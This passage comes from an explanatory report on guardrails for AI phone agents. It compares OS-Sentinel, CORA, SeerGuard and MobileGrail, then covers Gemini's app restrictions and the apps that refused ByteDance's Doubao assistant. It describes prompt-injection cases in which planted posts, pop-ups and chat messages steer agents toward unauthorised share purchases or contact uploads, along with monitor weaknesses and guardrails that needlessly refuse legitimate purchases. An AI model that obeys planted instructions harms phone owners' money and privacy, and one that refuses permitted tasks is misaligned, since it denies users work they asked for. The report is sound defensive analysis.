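More information clearly helped, but the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and half of the requests they saw were bad. A phone's owner who sees a bad request once a month would probably catch a smaller share of them.

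Watching the agent continuously has similar limits. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as a confusing question that led one agent to consent to personalised advertising. Agents avoided more of these tricks when a person supervised them, but supervising narrowed the person's attention and added to their mental load.

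### OS-Sentinel: fixed rules and a model's judgment

A program can check every action without tiring and refer only suspicious ones to the owner. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with fixed rules and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text.

OS-Sentinel raises an alarm if either its rules or its vision-language model finds a problem. The rules check the screen for sensitive words and for patterns such as card numbers and passwords. They also compare details of the phone's system files between steps, because an unexpected change may mean that something has altered permissions or settings. This comparison can detect a change only after it has happened. The vision-language model checks the screenshot and the agent's action for dangers that depend on context, such as sharing a calendar that shows a visit to a psychiatric clinic.

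To test it, Sun and colleagues built MobileRisk, a set of 204 recorded phone runs. Half of the runs are unsafe, and people marked the first unsafe step in each. Of the 102 safe runs, 51 are corrected versions of unsafe ones, which makes them harder to tell from the unsafe runs.

OS-Sentinel classified 71.7% of whole runs correctly when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which classified 60.2% correctly without the rules. When it used GPT-4o, it classified 60.8% correctly, the same as GPT-4o alone. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

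OS-Sentinel was much worse at finding the right moment to step in, with a best score of 31.4 out of 100 for locating the first unsafe step. Under the paper's formula, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 50, because it would get full marks on the safe runs.

### CORA: a limit on average harm

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tries to give the owner a numerical estimate of how much harm will get past its checks, which OS-Sentinel does not provide. One model gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone performs the action. If it is higher, a second model decides whether to ask the user, send the agent back to reconsider, or end the task. Both models judge the action against the user's original request and treat text on the screen only as evidence.

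The threshold comes from a method called conformal risk control. The developer first collects $n$ actions that people or software have labelled as harmful or harmless. The user chooses a limit $\alpha$ on harm, such as 1%. CORA then picks the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{H(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $H(\tau)$ is the number of harmful actions in the collection that the threshold would let through. With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, CORA can let through at most nine, since (9 + 1) / 1,000 is exactly 1%. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful too.

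CORA guarantees that, on average, at most a share $\alpha$ of new actions will be both harmful and carried out automatically. This holds even if the risk scores are inaccurate, because poor scores only make CORA stop more actions.

But the guarantee assumes that new actions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, roughly that they come from the same mix and that their order doesn't matter. This assumption fails on phones because owners install new apps, developers redesign screens, and each action in a task depends on the one before. Feng and colleagues partly correct for this by giving more weight to labelled actions from the apps the owner uses most, and by keeping actions from the same part of a run together. An attacker who writes a message to get a low risk score also breaks the assumption, and reweighting apps doesn't fix that.

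Even when the assumption holds, the limit is weaker than it sounds. A limit of 1% per action would still allow an average of 0.14 harmful actions in a fourteen-step task, or about one in every seven such tasks. If fewer than 1% of an agent's actions are harmful before any checks, CORA can meet the limit by allowing every action. The formula also gives all harmful actions the same weight, whether they result in a mistaken "like" or an emptied bank account.

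Feng and colleagues tested CORA on Phone-Harm, their own benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. The harmful tasks include harmful requests, planted instructions and ordinary mistakes. On these tasks CORA had a harm rate of 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, an agent with no guardrail. CORA scored much higher, 79.8% compared with 44.4%, on a measure of whether the agent responded correctly to each task as a whole. The researchers point out that a low harm rate can mean an agent gave up early, but these results are still only weak evidence that CORA reduces harm.

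CORA intervened needlessly 19.23% of the time on the harmful tasks and 0.42% on the harmless ones. The 0.42% rate would be excellent in daily use, but on MobileRisk, CORA raised false alarms in 53.9% of the safe runs.

### SeerGuard: predicting what a tap will do

Whether a tap is dangerous depends on what happens next. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to predict the result of an action before judging it. The model first rejects openly malicious requests. During the task, it reads each screenshot and proposed action, describes in words what the next screen will show, and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task.

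In one test, a user asked an agent to check the latest post in a note-sharing app, and the post contained an instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. When the agent tried to open the trading app, SeerGuard predicted an unauthorised purchase and stopped it. The same base model without SeerGuard's training classified the action as safe.

Yu and colleagues tested three agents on MobileSafetyBench. They report scores that combine harmful completions with needless refusals, and separating the two gives these approximate rates:

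| Model running the agent | High-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but the two stronger agents also completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks. The training data may be partly responsible. In one synthetic example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, but tapping the checkout button is labelled "unsafe" because the payment is supposedly unauthorised. A model trained on such examples will tend to refuse purchases that the user has asked for.

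The action check took about 1.7 seconds per step. Yu and colleagues also ran SeerGuard's model on MobileRisk, alongside a version of OS-Sentinel that used Qwen3-VL. The published results allow a comparison of all three guardrails:

| Guardrail | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Sentinel | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| CORA | 76.5% | 53.9% |
| SeerGuard | 79.4% | 40.2% |

False alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary use, because half of MobileRisk's safe runs closely resemble unsafe ones. Still, users would soon learn to ignore or turn off a guardrail that stopped two in five legitimate tasks of this kind.

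### MobileGrail: a transfer to the wrong person

A guardrail that runs in the cloud has to receive the owner's screens, which undoes much of the benefit of hiding personal data from the agent's provider. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, built a guardrail with about 2 billion parameters, small enough to run on the phone. A model of this size can handle only a short history, so MobileGrail receives the current screen and at most the three steps before it. It can therefore misjudge an action when the relevant evidence comes from an earlier step.

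Suppose the owner asks the agent to send Daniel $30, and Daniel's number is in WhatsApp.

- At step 2, the agent reads the number in WhatsApp. It ends in 0173.
- At step 6, the agent is in a payment app and selects a recipient with a different number.
- At step 7, it enters the amount.
- At step 8, it taps "Send", which opens a confirmation screen.
- At step 9, it taps "Confirm", and the money goes to the wrong person.

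By step 6, the WhatsApp screen is no longer in MobileGrail's short history. Nothing on the payment screen shows that the recipient is wrong, so a guardrail without a longer memory would have to either allow this payment or block every payment it couldn't verify.

MobileGrail therefore keeps written notes and updates them at every step. One part records what the owner has authorised, including details the agent has looked up, such as Daniel's number and where it came from. Another part records instructions and actions that the owner has not authorised. If a group chat message contains an instruction to upload the owner's contact list for "attendance verification", MobileGrail records it so that it can later recognise the upload as outside the task.

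The notes also list what the agent has already finished. If the owner asked for one transfer and the agent has made it, a second identical transfer exceeds the request. Checking the list could catch a second payment that the agent attempts because a slow app still shows the "Send" button.

A vague request gives an agent only limited authority. Under MobileGrail's rules, "do what Ella tells you" does not authorise a transfer to Ella's account. The owner would have to approve that transfer specifically.

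Zhang and colleagues tested MobileGrail on 35 pairs of identical actions, where the owner had authorised only one action in each pair. A version with full notes blocked the unauthorised action and allowed the authorised one in 22 pairs. Without the notes on authorisation, it did so in only 7.

### When the guardrail should step in

At each step, MobileGrail labels the action "safe" or "unsafe" and decides whether to allow or block it. An action is unsafe only if it would itself cause the violation. In the example, the unsafe action is tapping "Confirm" at step 9. Selecting the wrong recipient at step 6 still counts as safe because the agent could go back and correct it.

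The intervention window runs from the first action that doesn't follow from the owner's request to the committing action, which in this case means steps 6 to 9. MobileGrail may block at any step in this window and must block at step 9. When it blocks, it sends the agent a description of the problem, and the agent can correct the recipient and continue.

The correct label for the "Send" button at step 8 is "safe", since no money moves. Zhang and colleagues don't count "unsafe" as an error there, because a guardrail can't always determine whether a button completes an operation or opens another confirmation. Buttons can differ even within a single app such as Dropbox, where tapping "Delete link" opens a confirmation screen, but tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file at once.

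A committing action can be reversible. Without permission, making a private file public is a violation even if nobody has received the link yet, and so is deleting a photo even if the owner could recover it from the trash.

### Training MobileGrail

The researchers needed apps that record what each tap does so they could tell which action causes a violation. They built an environment of 32 apps, made up of 22 mock apps and 10 real apps or parts of Android with prepared data. The apps cover messaging, banking, shopping, travel, health, and home and car control. No real money is involved, so an agent can complete a fraudulent payment, and the app's records show exactly when it happened.

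MobileGrail first learned from 21,605 steps that a much larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had annotated. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, then adjusted its timing. The reward for the decision to block or allow was

$$r^b = \begin{cases} +2 \text{ for blocking, } -2 \text{ for allowing} & \text{at a committing action} \\ 0 \text{ for either} & \text{earlier in the window} \\ +1 \text{ for allowing, } -1 \text{ for blocking} & \text{outside the window} \end{cases}$$

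A committing action here is one that completes a violation. The safety label earned a separate reward of +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, except that "unsafe" earned 0 on ambiguous buttons such as "Send". Calling step 9 unsafe and blocking it therefore earned +3 in total, and calling it safe and allowing it earned −3. MobileGrail lost a point on the decision if it blocked the agent at step 3, before anything had gone wrong. The middle case in the formula is worth 0, so MobileGrail could block at step 6 or wait without losing points on the decision.

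### How well MobileGrail works

MobileVeto, the benchmark used to test MobileGrail, contains 210 runs with violations, each paired with a harmless run in which the same kind of operation is allowed. For example, an agent might send a document to two people when the owner named only one, while in the paired run the owner named both. Nine of the benchmark's apps did not appear in training.

| Guardrail | Violations intercepted | Violations let through | Blocked too early | Harmless runs interrupted |
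|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGrail (on the phone) | 76.2% | 20.3% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Same small model before training | 64.5% | 34.1% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (cloud) | 95.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 (cloud) | 87.2% | 10.0% | 20.3% | 8.1% |
| OS-Sentinel with Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 60.7% | 22.4% | 57.1% |

Training improved MobileGrail's timing much more than its ability to catch violations. Learning to imitate the larger model cut early blocking from 58.6% to 11.0%, and reinforcement learning then halved that rate. MobileGrail intercepted almost the same share of violations in new apps (76.0%) as in familiar ones (76.7%), so it seems to have learned more than patterns specific to particular apps.

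Gemini 3.8 Flash was still much better at catching violations and interrupted half as many harmless runs. An owner who chooses MobileGrail gains privacy but loses some protection against wrong payments.

MobileGrail also guarded a live agent running on Qwen3.8-27B against GhostEI-Bench's pop-up and fake-message attacks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3 of the 110 tasks, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because the agent could use the guardrail's feedback to return to its task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because the benchmark counts an attack as partly successful if the guardrail interrupts it before the committing action. The vulnerability rate includes these attacks, so it fell only from 34.2% to 26.6%. GPT-6-Luna, a stronger model, had a rate of 11.8% without a guardrail, so choosing a better agent may help more than adding a guardrail to a weaker one.

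A compressed version of MobileGrail took a median of 4.7 seconds per check on a device with a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a processor for high-end phones. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 5.1 seconds over the network. The compressed version reasons more briefly and was not trained with reinforcement learning. It intercepted 71.4% of violations, compared with 76.2% for the full version, and interrupted 14.3% of harmless runs. At 4.7 seconds per check, it would add more than a minute to a fourteen-step task.

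### The dispute over OS-Sentinel's labels

Zhang and colleagues argue that guardrails trained on MobileRisk's labels learn to step in at the wrong time, because the labels mark where a risk first appears rather than the action that does the damage. In one run, the user asks the agent to clear an app cache. The label marks step 7, where the agent taps "Show all items", but the agent doesn't confirm the removal until step 28. In another run, the label marks a one-second wait after the agent opens an app for changing the phone's location. A guardrail trained on these labels could learn to treat opening an app or viewing a list as dangerous.

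They also object that the scoring penalises early and late alarms equally, even though an early alarm is a nuisance and a late one comes after the money has gone. They accept that the labels may correctly record when a task becomes risky, but object to using them to decide when to block.

Sun and colleagues wrote their paper before this criticism and have not answered it directly. In the paper, they argue that a guardrail should catch as much as possible, even if it raises frequent alarms, because a false alarm only causes a pause, whereas a missed danger can cause a permanent loss. Developers can also make OS-Sentinel less sensitive, for example by requiring both the rules and the model to detect a danger before it raises an alarm.

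This defence is reasonable for a single alarm but weaker for a guardrail in daily use. OS-Sentinel interrupted 57.1% of MobileVeto's harmless runs, and an owner who sees that many false alarms will probably start approving them without reading. The defence also doesn't justify marking a one-second wait as the moment to intervene.

However, the comparison on MobileVeto is not entirely fair to OS-Sentinel. The benchmark uses MobileGrail's definition of a violation, and the researchers gave the other large models detailed instructions based on that definition but left OS-Sentinel with its own criteria. OS-Sentinel's 39.3% therefore reflects both the two systems' different criteria for stepping in and how well each one detects danger.

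### What the misses mean for payments

MobileGrail let 20.3% of violations through, or about one in five. Its miss rate was higher, at 23.8%, because a violation counted as intercepted only if MobileGrail both blocked the action and labelled it unsafe. It blocked another 3.5% of violations, which would still have protected the owner, but labelled them safe.

If this rate applies to payments and the misses are independent, an agent that attempts three wrong payments has about an even chance of completing at least one. A determined attacker could probably do better, because the researchers designed MobileVeto's attacks to fool the agent, not the guardrail. Jin and colleagues' results show how much more often an attack succeeds once software has adapted it to its target.

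Asking the owner to confirm each payment would catch some of the wrong payments that MobileGrail missed. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved between 24% and 55% of forbidden requests, depending on the display. If owners approved the same share of the missed payments, between 5% and 11% of all wrong payments would still go through. This estimate is optimistic because the two checks can fail for the same reason. For example, a payment to a recipient with the right name and the wrong number could pass both.

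False alarms also matter because most payments are legitimate. If one payment in a thousand were wrong, MobileGrail would probably stop it, but at its false-alarm rate on MobileVeto it would also interrupt about 157 correct ones. Ordinary payments should trigger fewer false alarms than MobileVeto's deliberately difficult cases, and the agent can resolve some alarms without involving the owner. But even at a tenth of the MobileVeto rate, there would be about 20 false alarms for every wrong payment stopped.

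For ride fares and takeaway orders, stopping four out of five wrong payments would be a real improvement, since each loss is small and the company may refund it. But with an instant bank transfer, a single missed error can cost the owner everything in the account. None of these guardrails limits the size of that loss, though the owner can do so by keeping only a small balance in any account the agent can use.

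## Limiting which apps an agent can reach on a real phone

Restricting an agent to certain apps limits the damage it can do, even when a guardrail misses a mistake. An agent that can't open a bank's app, for example, can't empty the account through it. But the restriction also makes the agent less useful, and somebody has to decide which apps to allow. Google keeps a list of the apps Gemini is permitted to use. ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, at first let its Doubao Phone Assistant operate most of the apps on a phone. After a dispute with the makers of some of China's largest apps, ByteDance gave developers a way to refuse the assistant access.

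### How Gemini's virtual window works

Gemini's virtual window depends on an Android feature called Computer Control, which Google explains in its developer guide, *Android Computer Control*. Suppose the owner asks for a ride to the airport.

1. Gemini asks Android for a session and names the apps it wants to use, up to a maximum of six. Only an assistant that the manufacturer has installed on the phone can do this, and only one session can run at a time.
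2. If Gemini hasn't automated the ride app before, Android asks the owner for permission.
3. Android opens the ride app on a virtual display, much as it would cast an app to a television. Gemini takes screenshots of that display and sends taps, swipes and text to it.
4. Gemini can hand control to the owner, for example to confirm the ride.

The owner can keep using the phone's own screen while the agent works. This separation probably also defeats some of the attacks that Wu and colleagues tested. Their pop-ups and invisible layers covered the app that the agent was using, but drawing over the owner's screen doesn't by itself cover the virtual display.

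Android can also stop the agent from leaving the apps named for the session. *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, a change to Android's source code by Ramin, defines three levels of restriction. The strict level allows only the named apps. The relaxed level also allows apps that have no icon to tap, often components that other apps use, such as a file picker. With no policy set, the agent can reach everything except the component that manages permissions.

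Under the strict level, if an instruction planted in the ride app told Gemini to open the owner's messages, Android would block the attempt. The code alone doesn't show which level the phones on sale use, and Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) mentions only "limited apps".

### What the window leaves exposed

The ride app in the virtual window is the owner's own app, signed in to their account with their saved addresses and payment card, so a tap on "Confirm ride" orders a real car. The window limits which apps Gemini can reach, but it can't reverse anything Gemini does in them.

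Google still receives screenshots of whatever the app shows, and the window doesn't filter out text written by strangers, such as a driver's message or a restaurant's description. Guo and colleagues' attacks used this kind of content. If a session includes several apps, an instruction in one could lead the agent to copy private information into another permitted app.

### Google's list of permitted apps

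Google sends phones a list of the apps that Gemini may automate. Siddiqui found that each entry pairs an app's package name (its internal identifier) with the developer's signing certificate. Developers sign their Android apps with a private key, and the certificate lets the phone check which key they used. Someone who makes a fake ride app can copy the real one's package name but can't sign the fake with the real developer's key. This check protects against a real weakness, since all four commercial agents in Wu and colleagues' tests were fooled by an app with a copied name.

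Gemini's automation began in March 2026 with six apps: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. In July, Google said it was expanding to more than 40. Siddiqui counted 106 apps on 10 November and 114 on a newer version of Android two days later. An experimental version had 134 entries, including 20 additional test entries.

Gemini can operate fewer apps than that total. The total includes test entries that Google may never release, and some of the other 114 apps don't work yet. For example, Gemini can't directly operate Microsoft Word or Outlook, though both are on the list.

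The list also affects which companies get an owner's business. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google extended the feature to the UK, India and Japan on 10 November. In India, the list includes the food delivery app Zomato but not its rival Swiggy, which can't receive orders through Gemini until Google adds it. When Siddiqui asked for a meal from a nearby restaurant, Gemini found the dish on Zomato, chose the portion size, added a free dessert and left the payment to him.

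The kinds of app on the list matter more for safety than the number of apps. The first six sell meals, coffee and rides, so a mistake usually costs little. The list now also includes Outlook, Teams and Slack, which contain private messages and text from outsiders. If Gemini starts to operate them, it will be exposed to the kind of attack that worked well in MobileWorldSafety, where researchers planted instructions in emails and text messages. Google advertises tasks in travel, tickets, shopping and food, but not banking.

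### Who controls Gemini's access

The owner can set screen automation to "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google also promises switches for individual apps and a history of which apps each assistant used in the past 24 hours. The history could show the owner that an agent had opened an app it had no reason to use, though only afterwards.

App developers have less say. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says that the preinstalled assistant is in control when Computer Control is used. An assistant can automate an app without any changes to the app, and Google's guide to the feature describes no setting that lets a developer refuse. According to McCullough, Google has worked with a small group of developers on the feature, so the makers of the first few apps may well have agreed to take part, but Google formally decides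 which apps go on the list.

### Doubao's first version

ByteDance built Doubao Phone Assistant with ZTE, which makes Nubia phones. According to *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025), an article in the Chongqing newspaper 重庆商报, ZTE passed its own system-level permission to ByteDance. The assistant could therefore read the screen and tap in other companies' apps without an arrangement with their developers. In one demonstration, it compared prices across several shopping apps and ordered the cheapest product.

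Pandaily's *Doubao Phone Assistant Technical Preview Debuts as First True System-Level AI* reports that a preview of ByteDance's assistant went on sale on 1 December 2025 on the Nubia M153, an engineering prototype that cost 3,499 yuan. According to 符 (2026), in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀*, WeChat began logging out some owners the next day after they had used Doubao in the Tencent messaging and payment app. WeChat warned them about an abnormal login environment. On 3 December, ByteDance turned off automation in WeChat. WeChat said it had taken no special action and that the agent might have triggered its existing security controls.

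Owners then had trouble logging in to other apps, including Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, and some banking apps showed risk warnings. On 5 December, ByteDance restricted automation in financial apps, games and apps that reward users for activity. It also proposed writing rules with the app makers.

WeChat's explanation is plausible. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes the warnings and logouts to the assistant triggering the platforms' security controls by imitating human actions. These controls are meant to detect fraud and bots, and an agent that taps through someone's account can look like either. But Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at SMU in Singapore, was surprised that the conflict became a full blockade so quickly, and that ZTE had granted such powerful permissions without the app developers' consent.

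ByteDance took steps to protect screen content. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), a technology vendor's summary of ByteDance's privacy white paper, describes the use of trusted execution environments, sealed areas of hardware that isolate data from the rest of a system. If they work as described, they make the data harder to steal or misuse. They don't limit which apps the agent can open.

### A protocol for refusing

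ByteDance released a consumer version on 14 September 2026, and the Nubia NaviX Ultra, a phone that included it, went on sale two days later. ByteDance also introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers state what the agent may do in their apps.

A developer can refuse automation in a whole app, on particular pages or for particular purposes. *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026), a report from the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), adds that developers can set separate limits on screenshots, simulated input and changes to content. A ride app could therefore let the agent compare fares but keep it off the payment page. Google's list is less precise because it can only include or exclude whole apps.

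The protocol began with a 30-day notice period, during which the agent could operate only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed. If a developer didn't reply, the agent could not operate that developer's apps.

That default reversed on 14 October. *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), from the technology site GeekPark (极客公园), explains that ByteDance is now gradually allowing automation of every app whose developer hasn't refused, in an order based on risk. A small developer who has never heard of SAEP will therefore permit automation by default. Developers can refuse later, and ByteDance says it will respond within three working days.

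### The apps that refused

When the notice period ended, ByteDance published a list of apps that had rejected its Doubao phone. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports the first count of 151, which ByteDance raised to 155 the same day. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026), a news report republished in Ningbo, breaks down the longer list.

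| Company | Apps that refused | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and affiliates | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba and affiliates | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Amap |
| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 | Kuaishou, Kling AI |
| Meituan and affiliates | 11 | Meituan |
| Ezviz and affiliates | 7 | Home security apps |
| Others | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, banks, phone networks |

The banks included Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Merchants Bank. Owners can still install these apps and use them by hand, but they can't ask Doubao to operate them. The refusals cover most of what people do on a phone every day, including messaging, shopping, ordering food, finding directions and banking, according to *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* from the business news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻).

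By 22 October, the list had grown to 166. 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) reports 22 new names, including the ride-hailing app Didi. ByteDance had also replaced the separate entries for financial apps with a single category that ByteDance itself now restricts. The category covers banking, payments, trusts, online finance and lending, so a bank no longer has to refuse access to keep the agent out of its app.

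This protects bank balances better than leaving the decision to each bank, since a small lender may never respond to the protocol. It doesn't protect money the agent can spend elsewhere. If a shopping app has a stored card and hasn't refused the agent, the agent could still buy something there by mistake.

### Why banks refused

ByteDance's list doesn't include reasons for the refusals, and few banks have explained theirs publicly. 中新经纬's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news service, has the most direct account. An official at a city bank in eastern China, which had also refused, cited concerns about the safety of customers' funds, leaks of sensitive data and unclear responsibility for losses. When a reporter called China Merchants Bank's credit card hotline as a customer, an employee mentioned security risks and advised using the app by hand.

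One unnamed official and one hotline employee can't speak for every bank, but their concerns are well founded. The official explained that an agent's screenshots can capture pop-up messages, notifications and chats, the same kind of accidental exposure that Cen and colleagues measured. Liu Xingliang, who heads an internet research institute, told the same reporter that people can repeat an ordinary tap that went wrong, but often can't cancel a transfer or a stock trade in time. A bank also has to work out whether a payment is what the customer wanted, and its fraud checks may not detect that an agent made it.

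The official left open the possibility of allowing agents later. He suggested that any simulated tap on a payment button should trigger a fingerprint, face or voice check, or require a hardware key.

### Rivalry between the companies

Security is a better explanation for the refusals by banks and payment apps than for some of the others. Tencent also kept the agent out of its music app Kugou, and the podcast app Ximalaya and the video app Mango TV refused it soon afterwards. These apps hold accounts and payment details, but an agent's mistake in a music app is unlikely to cost a user their savings.

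Commercial interests probably matter more here. Someone who wants a new phone now opens Taobao and looks through the products it recommends. If they ask ByteDance's Doubao to find the best deal instead, Taobao may still make the sale, but ByteDance decides what the customer sees first. Varakantham warns that agents will also threaten apps' advertising income by reducing the time people spend in them. *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster (央视新闻), says that app makers both worry about who is liable if something goes wrong and are reluctant to hand over the customers and data they have built up.

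The AI companies on the list have an even clearer reason to refuse access. DeepSeek and Kimi have their own users and services, and Doubao could operate the two apps merely as tools for its own tasks (吕, 2026, *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*).

WeChat's own plans are the best evidence that the objection isn't to agents in general. In June 2026, WeChat began letting AI use its mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside WeChat. Meituan and Didi were among the first companies to test this, and both later refused Doubao. They seem willing to let an agent order meals and rides when they can set the terms.

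### The case for letting the owner choose

The argument for ByteDance's original approach is that the phone's owner has authorised the agent. People are free to open Taobao, compare prices and buy something, so they should arguably be free to have software tap the same buttons. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the state broadcaster that platforms often fail to distinguish an agent acting for a user from malicious cheating software. A developer's refusal also applies to every owner, even those who understand and accept the risks.

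Liu replies that an app can let its customers act for themselves without agreeing to let a third party's agent act for them. This objection is strongest when the agent's mistakes harm someone else, such as a bank that has to refund a payment or a friend whose messages end up in a screenshot. For a task such as skipping a song, the phone's owner bears almost all the risk, so the case for letting them decide is much stronger.

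SAEP doesn't give the owner much control either. Developers choose whether to refuse the assistant access to their apps, and ByteDance decides how quickly to open the rest. The state broadcaster compares SAEP to robots.txt, a file that websites use to tell search engines which pages not to collect. Robots.txt succeeded because the whole industry adopted it, whereas SAEP so far governs one company's assistant on two phone models. Zheng says regulators will need to guide SAEP before it can become a standard.

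### How an app can block agents by itself

SAEP stops Doubao only because ByteDance honours the refusals. A developer who wants to keep out other agents has to use technical defences.

Android lets developers mark a window as secure, which keeps its contents out of ordinary screenshots. Many banking apps do this, so an agent that relies on screenshots receives a blank image. The agent may still be able to read the accessibility tree, which the setting doesn't hide.

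Since Android 14, developers can also mark individual elements as sensitive. Android then hides those elements from any accessibility service that hasn't declared itself a tool for people with disabilities. Google checks this declaration for apps in its Play store, but an agent the owner installs from elsewhere can make it falsely. A stricter app can check which accessibility services are on and refuse to run until the owner turns them off.

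These defences work poorly against an agent that the manufacturer has built into the phone. System software can have permission to capture even secure windows, and it doesn't need an accessibility service to tap the screen. So app companies also use their own servers to look for suspicious behaviour, and when they find it, they log the user out or ask them to prove they are human.

Such blocks affect the phone's owner, who may have done nothing wrong. On 24 September 2026, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Honor of Kings, a Tencent game, had shown them a warning about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant hadn't operated the game. If so, the phone itself may have triggered the warning and logout, but Yicai Global reports that the cause remains unconfirmed.

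### What blocking costs disabled users

If a banking app refuses to run while any accessibility service is on, a blind customer can't use a screen reader with it. Someone who can't touch the screen and controls the phone with a single switch would also be locked out.

Secure windows do less harm to blind users because screen readers mainly use the accessibility tree. But when a developer has forgotten to label a button, a blind person may ask an AI model to describe a screenshot, and a secure window makes that screenshot blank. It also stops them from sharing the screen with a sighted friend over a video call.

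Marking individual elements as sensitive is the most selective of these methods, because declared accessibility tools keep their access. It can still block general-purpose software that some disabled people depend on, such as an app that turns a long series of taps into one command.

Blocking an agent from an app can deprive users of useful help. People who have trouble seeing small text or tapping accurately may benefit most from being able to ask aloud for a ride. Developers could preserve more of this help by blocking only the pages where a mistake would do serious harm, as SAEP allows, instead of the whole app.

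### Platform rules at Google and Apple

Google Play's ban on autonomous use of the accessibility interface keeps most independent phone agents out of the store, and Computer Control works only with preinstalled assistants. An owner who wants a different agent generally has to install it from outside the store or control the phone from a computer.

The rules have a good safety reason, since criminals have long used accessibility services to steal from bank accounts. But they also favour Gemini and other preinstalled assistants over independent agents that may be just as safe. Owners who install an agent from outside Google's store lose the protection of its review, the virtual window and the certificate check.

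Apple's design is more restrictive. An ordinary iPhone app can't read another app's interface or tap in it, and it can record the rest of the screen only if the owner starts the recording. Researchers who want an agent to operate an iPhone usually connect it to a computer and use Apple's tools for testing apps. For everyday use, Apple's App Intents system lets developers declare actions that Siri and the Shortcuts app can carry out. These restrictions protect the iPhone's owner better against a rogue agent, but the owner can automate only what developers have chosen to offer.

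### Functions instead of screens

App Intents, Google's AppFunctions and WeChat's new system let an agent use an app through functions the app's developer has chosen to provide. A ride app could offer one function that returns a fare and another that requests a car, but none that changes the account's recovery address. A planted instruction then couldn't make the agent change that address through those functions.

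Functions can also reveal much less personal data than screenshots. An agent checking a fare would receive a price instead of a screenshot that shows the owner's home address and past trips.

Google says Gemini uses this method when it can, completing the task through a connected app instead of automating the screen. McCullough says AppFunctions already works with calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers.

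WeChat developers can either let AI use an existing mini-program or write functions specifically for AI. Tencent is also working with Honor and other phone makers so that a phone's assistant can use some of WeChat's features with permission. An owner could then ask the assistant for a ride, and the request would go through an interface that Tencent had approved.

The main drawback is limited coverage, because competing companies may take a long time to agree on terms. According to the state broadcaster's report, these agreements define permissions and responsibilities clearly but can't quickly cover every app.

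Functions also don't remove the need for checks. The data they return can contain planted instructions, which sometimes worked in MobileWorldSafety. A function that sends money will pay the wrong Anna if the agent supplies the wrong account number. It would be safer for the bank to offer a function that only prepares the transfer, so that no money is sent until the owner has checked the details in the bank's own app.

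## Replacing personal data and accounts with virtual ones

Even with limits on its apps and checks on its payments, an agent on a real phone works with the owner's own money, messages and accounts. A sandbox can keep these out of its reach by containing the agent's actions in an environment separate from the user's real device, data and accounts. In its fullest form, a sandbox holds only virtual data, meaning invented contacts, messages, locations and balances that stand in for a real person's. An agent can message the wrong contact or empty a bank account there without harming anyone.

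An agent can't run real errands in a sandbox that has only virtual data and accounts, because an invented balance won't pay for a ride to the airport. Such sandboxes are therefore mainly useful for testing and training agents. Companies also sell sandboxed phones for everyday errands, but the owner has to connect them to real accounts.

### Sending "hello" on WeChat

AgentBay, a service from Alibaba's cloud business, rents out remote computers, browsers and phones for agents to operate. Piao, Min and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBay*, give the example of a request to send "hello" to Zhang San on WeChat. (Zhang San is a Chinese placeholder name, like John Smith.)

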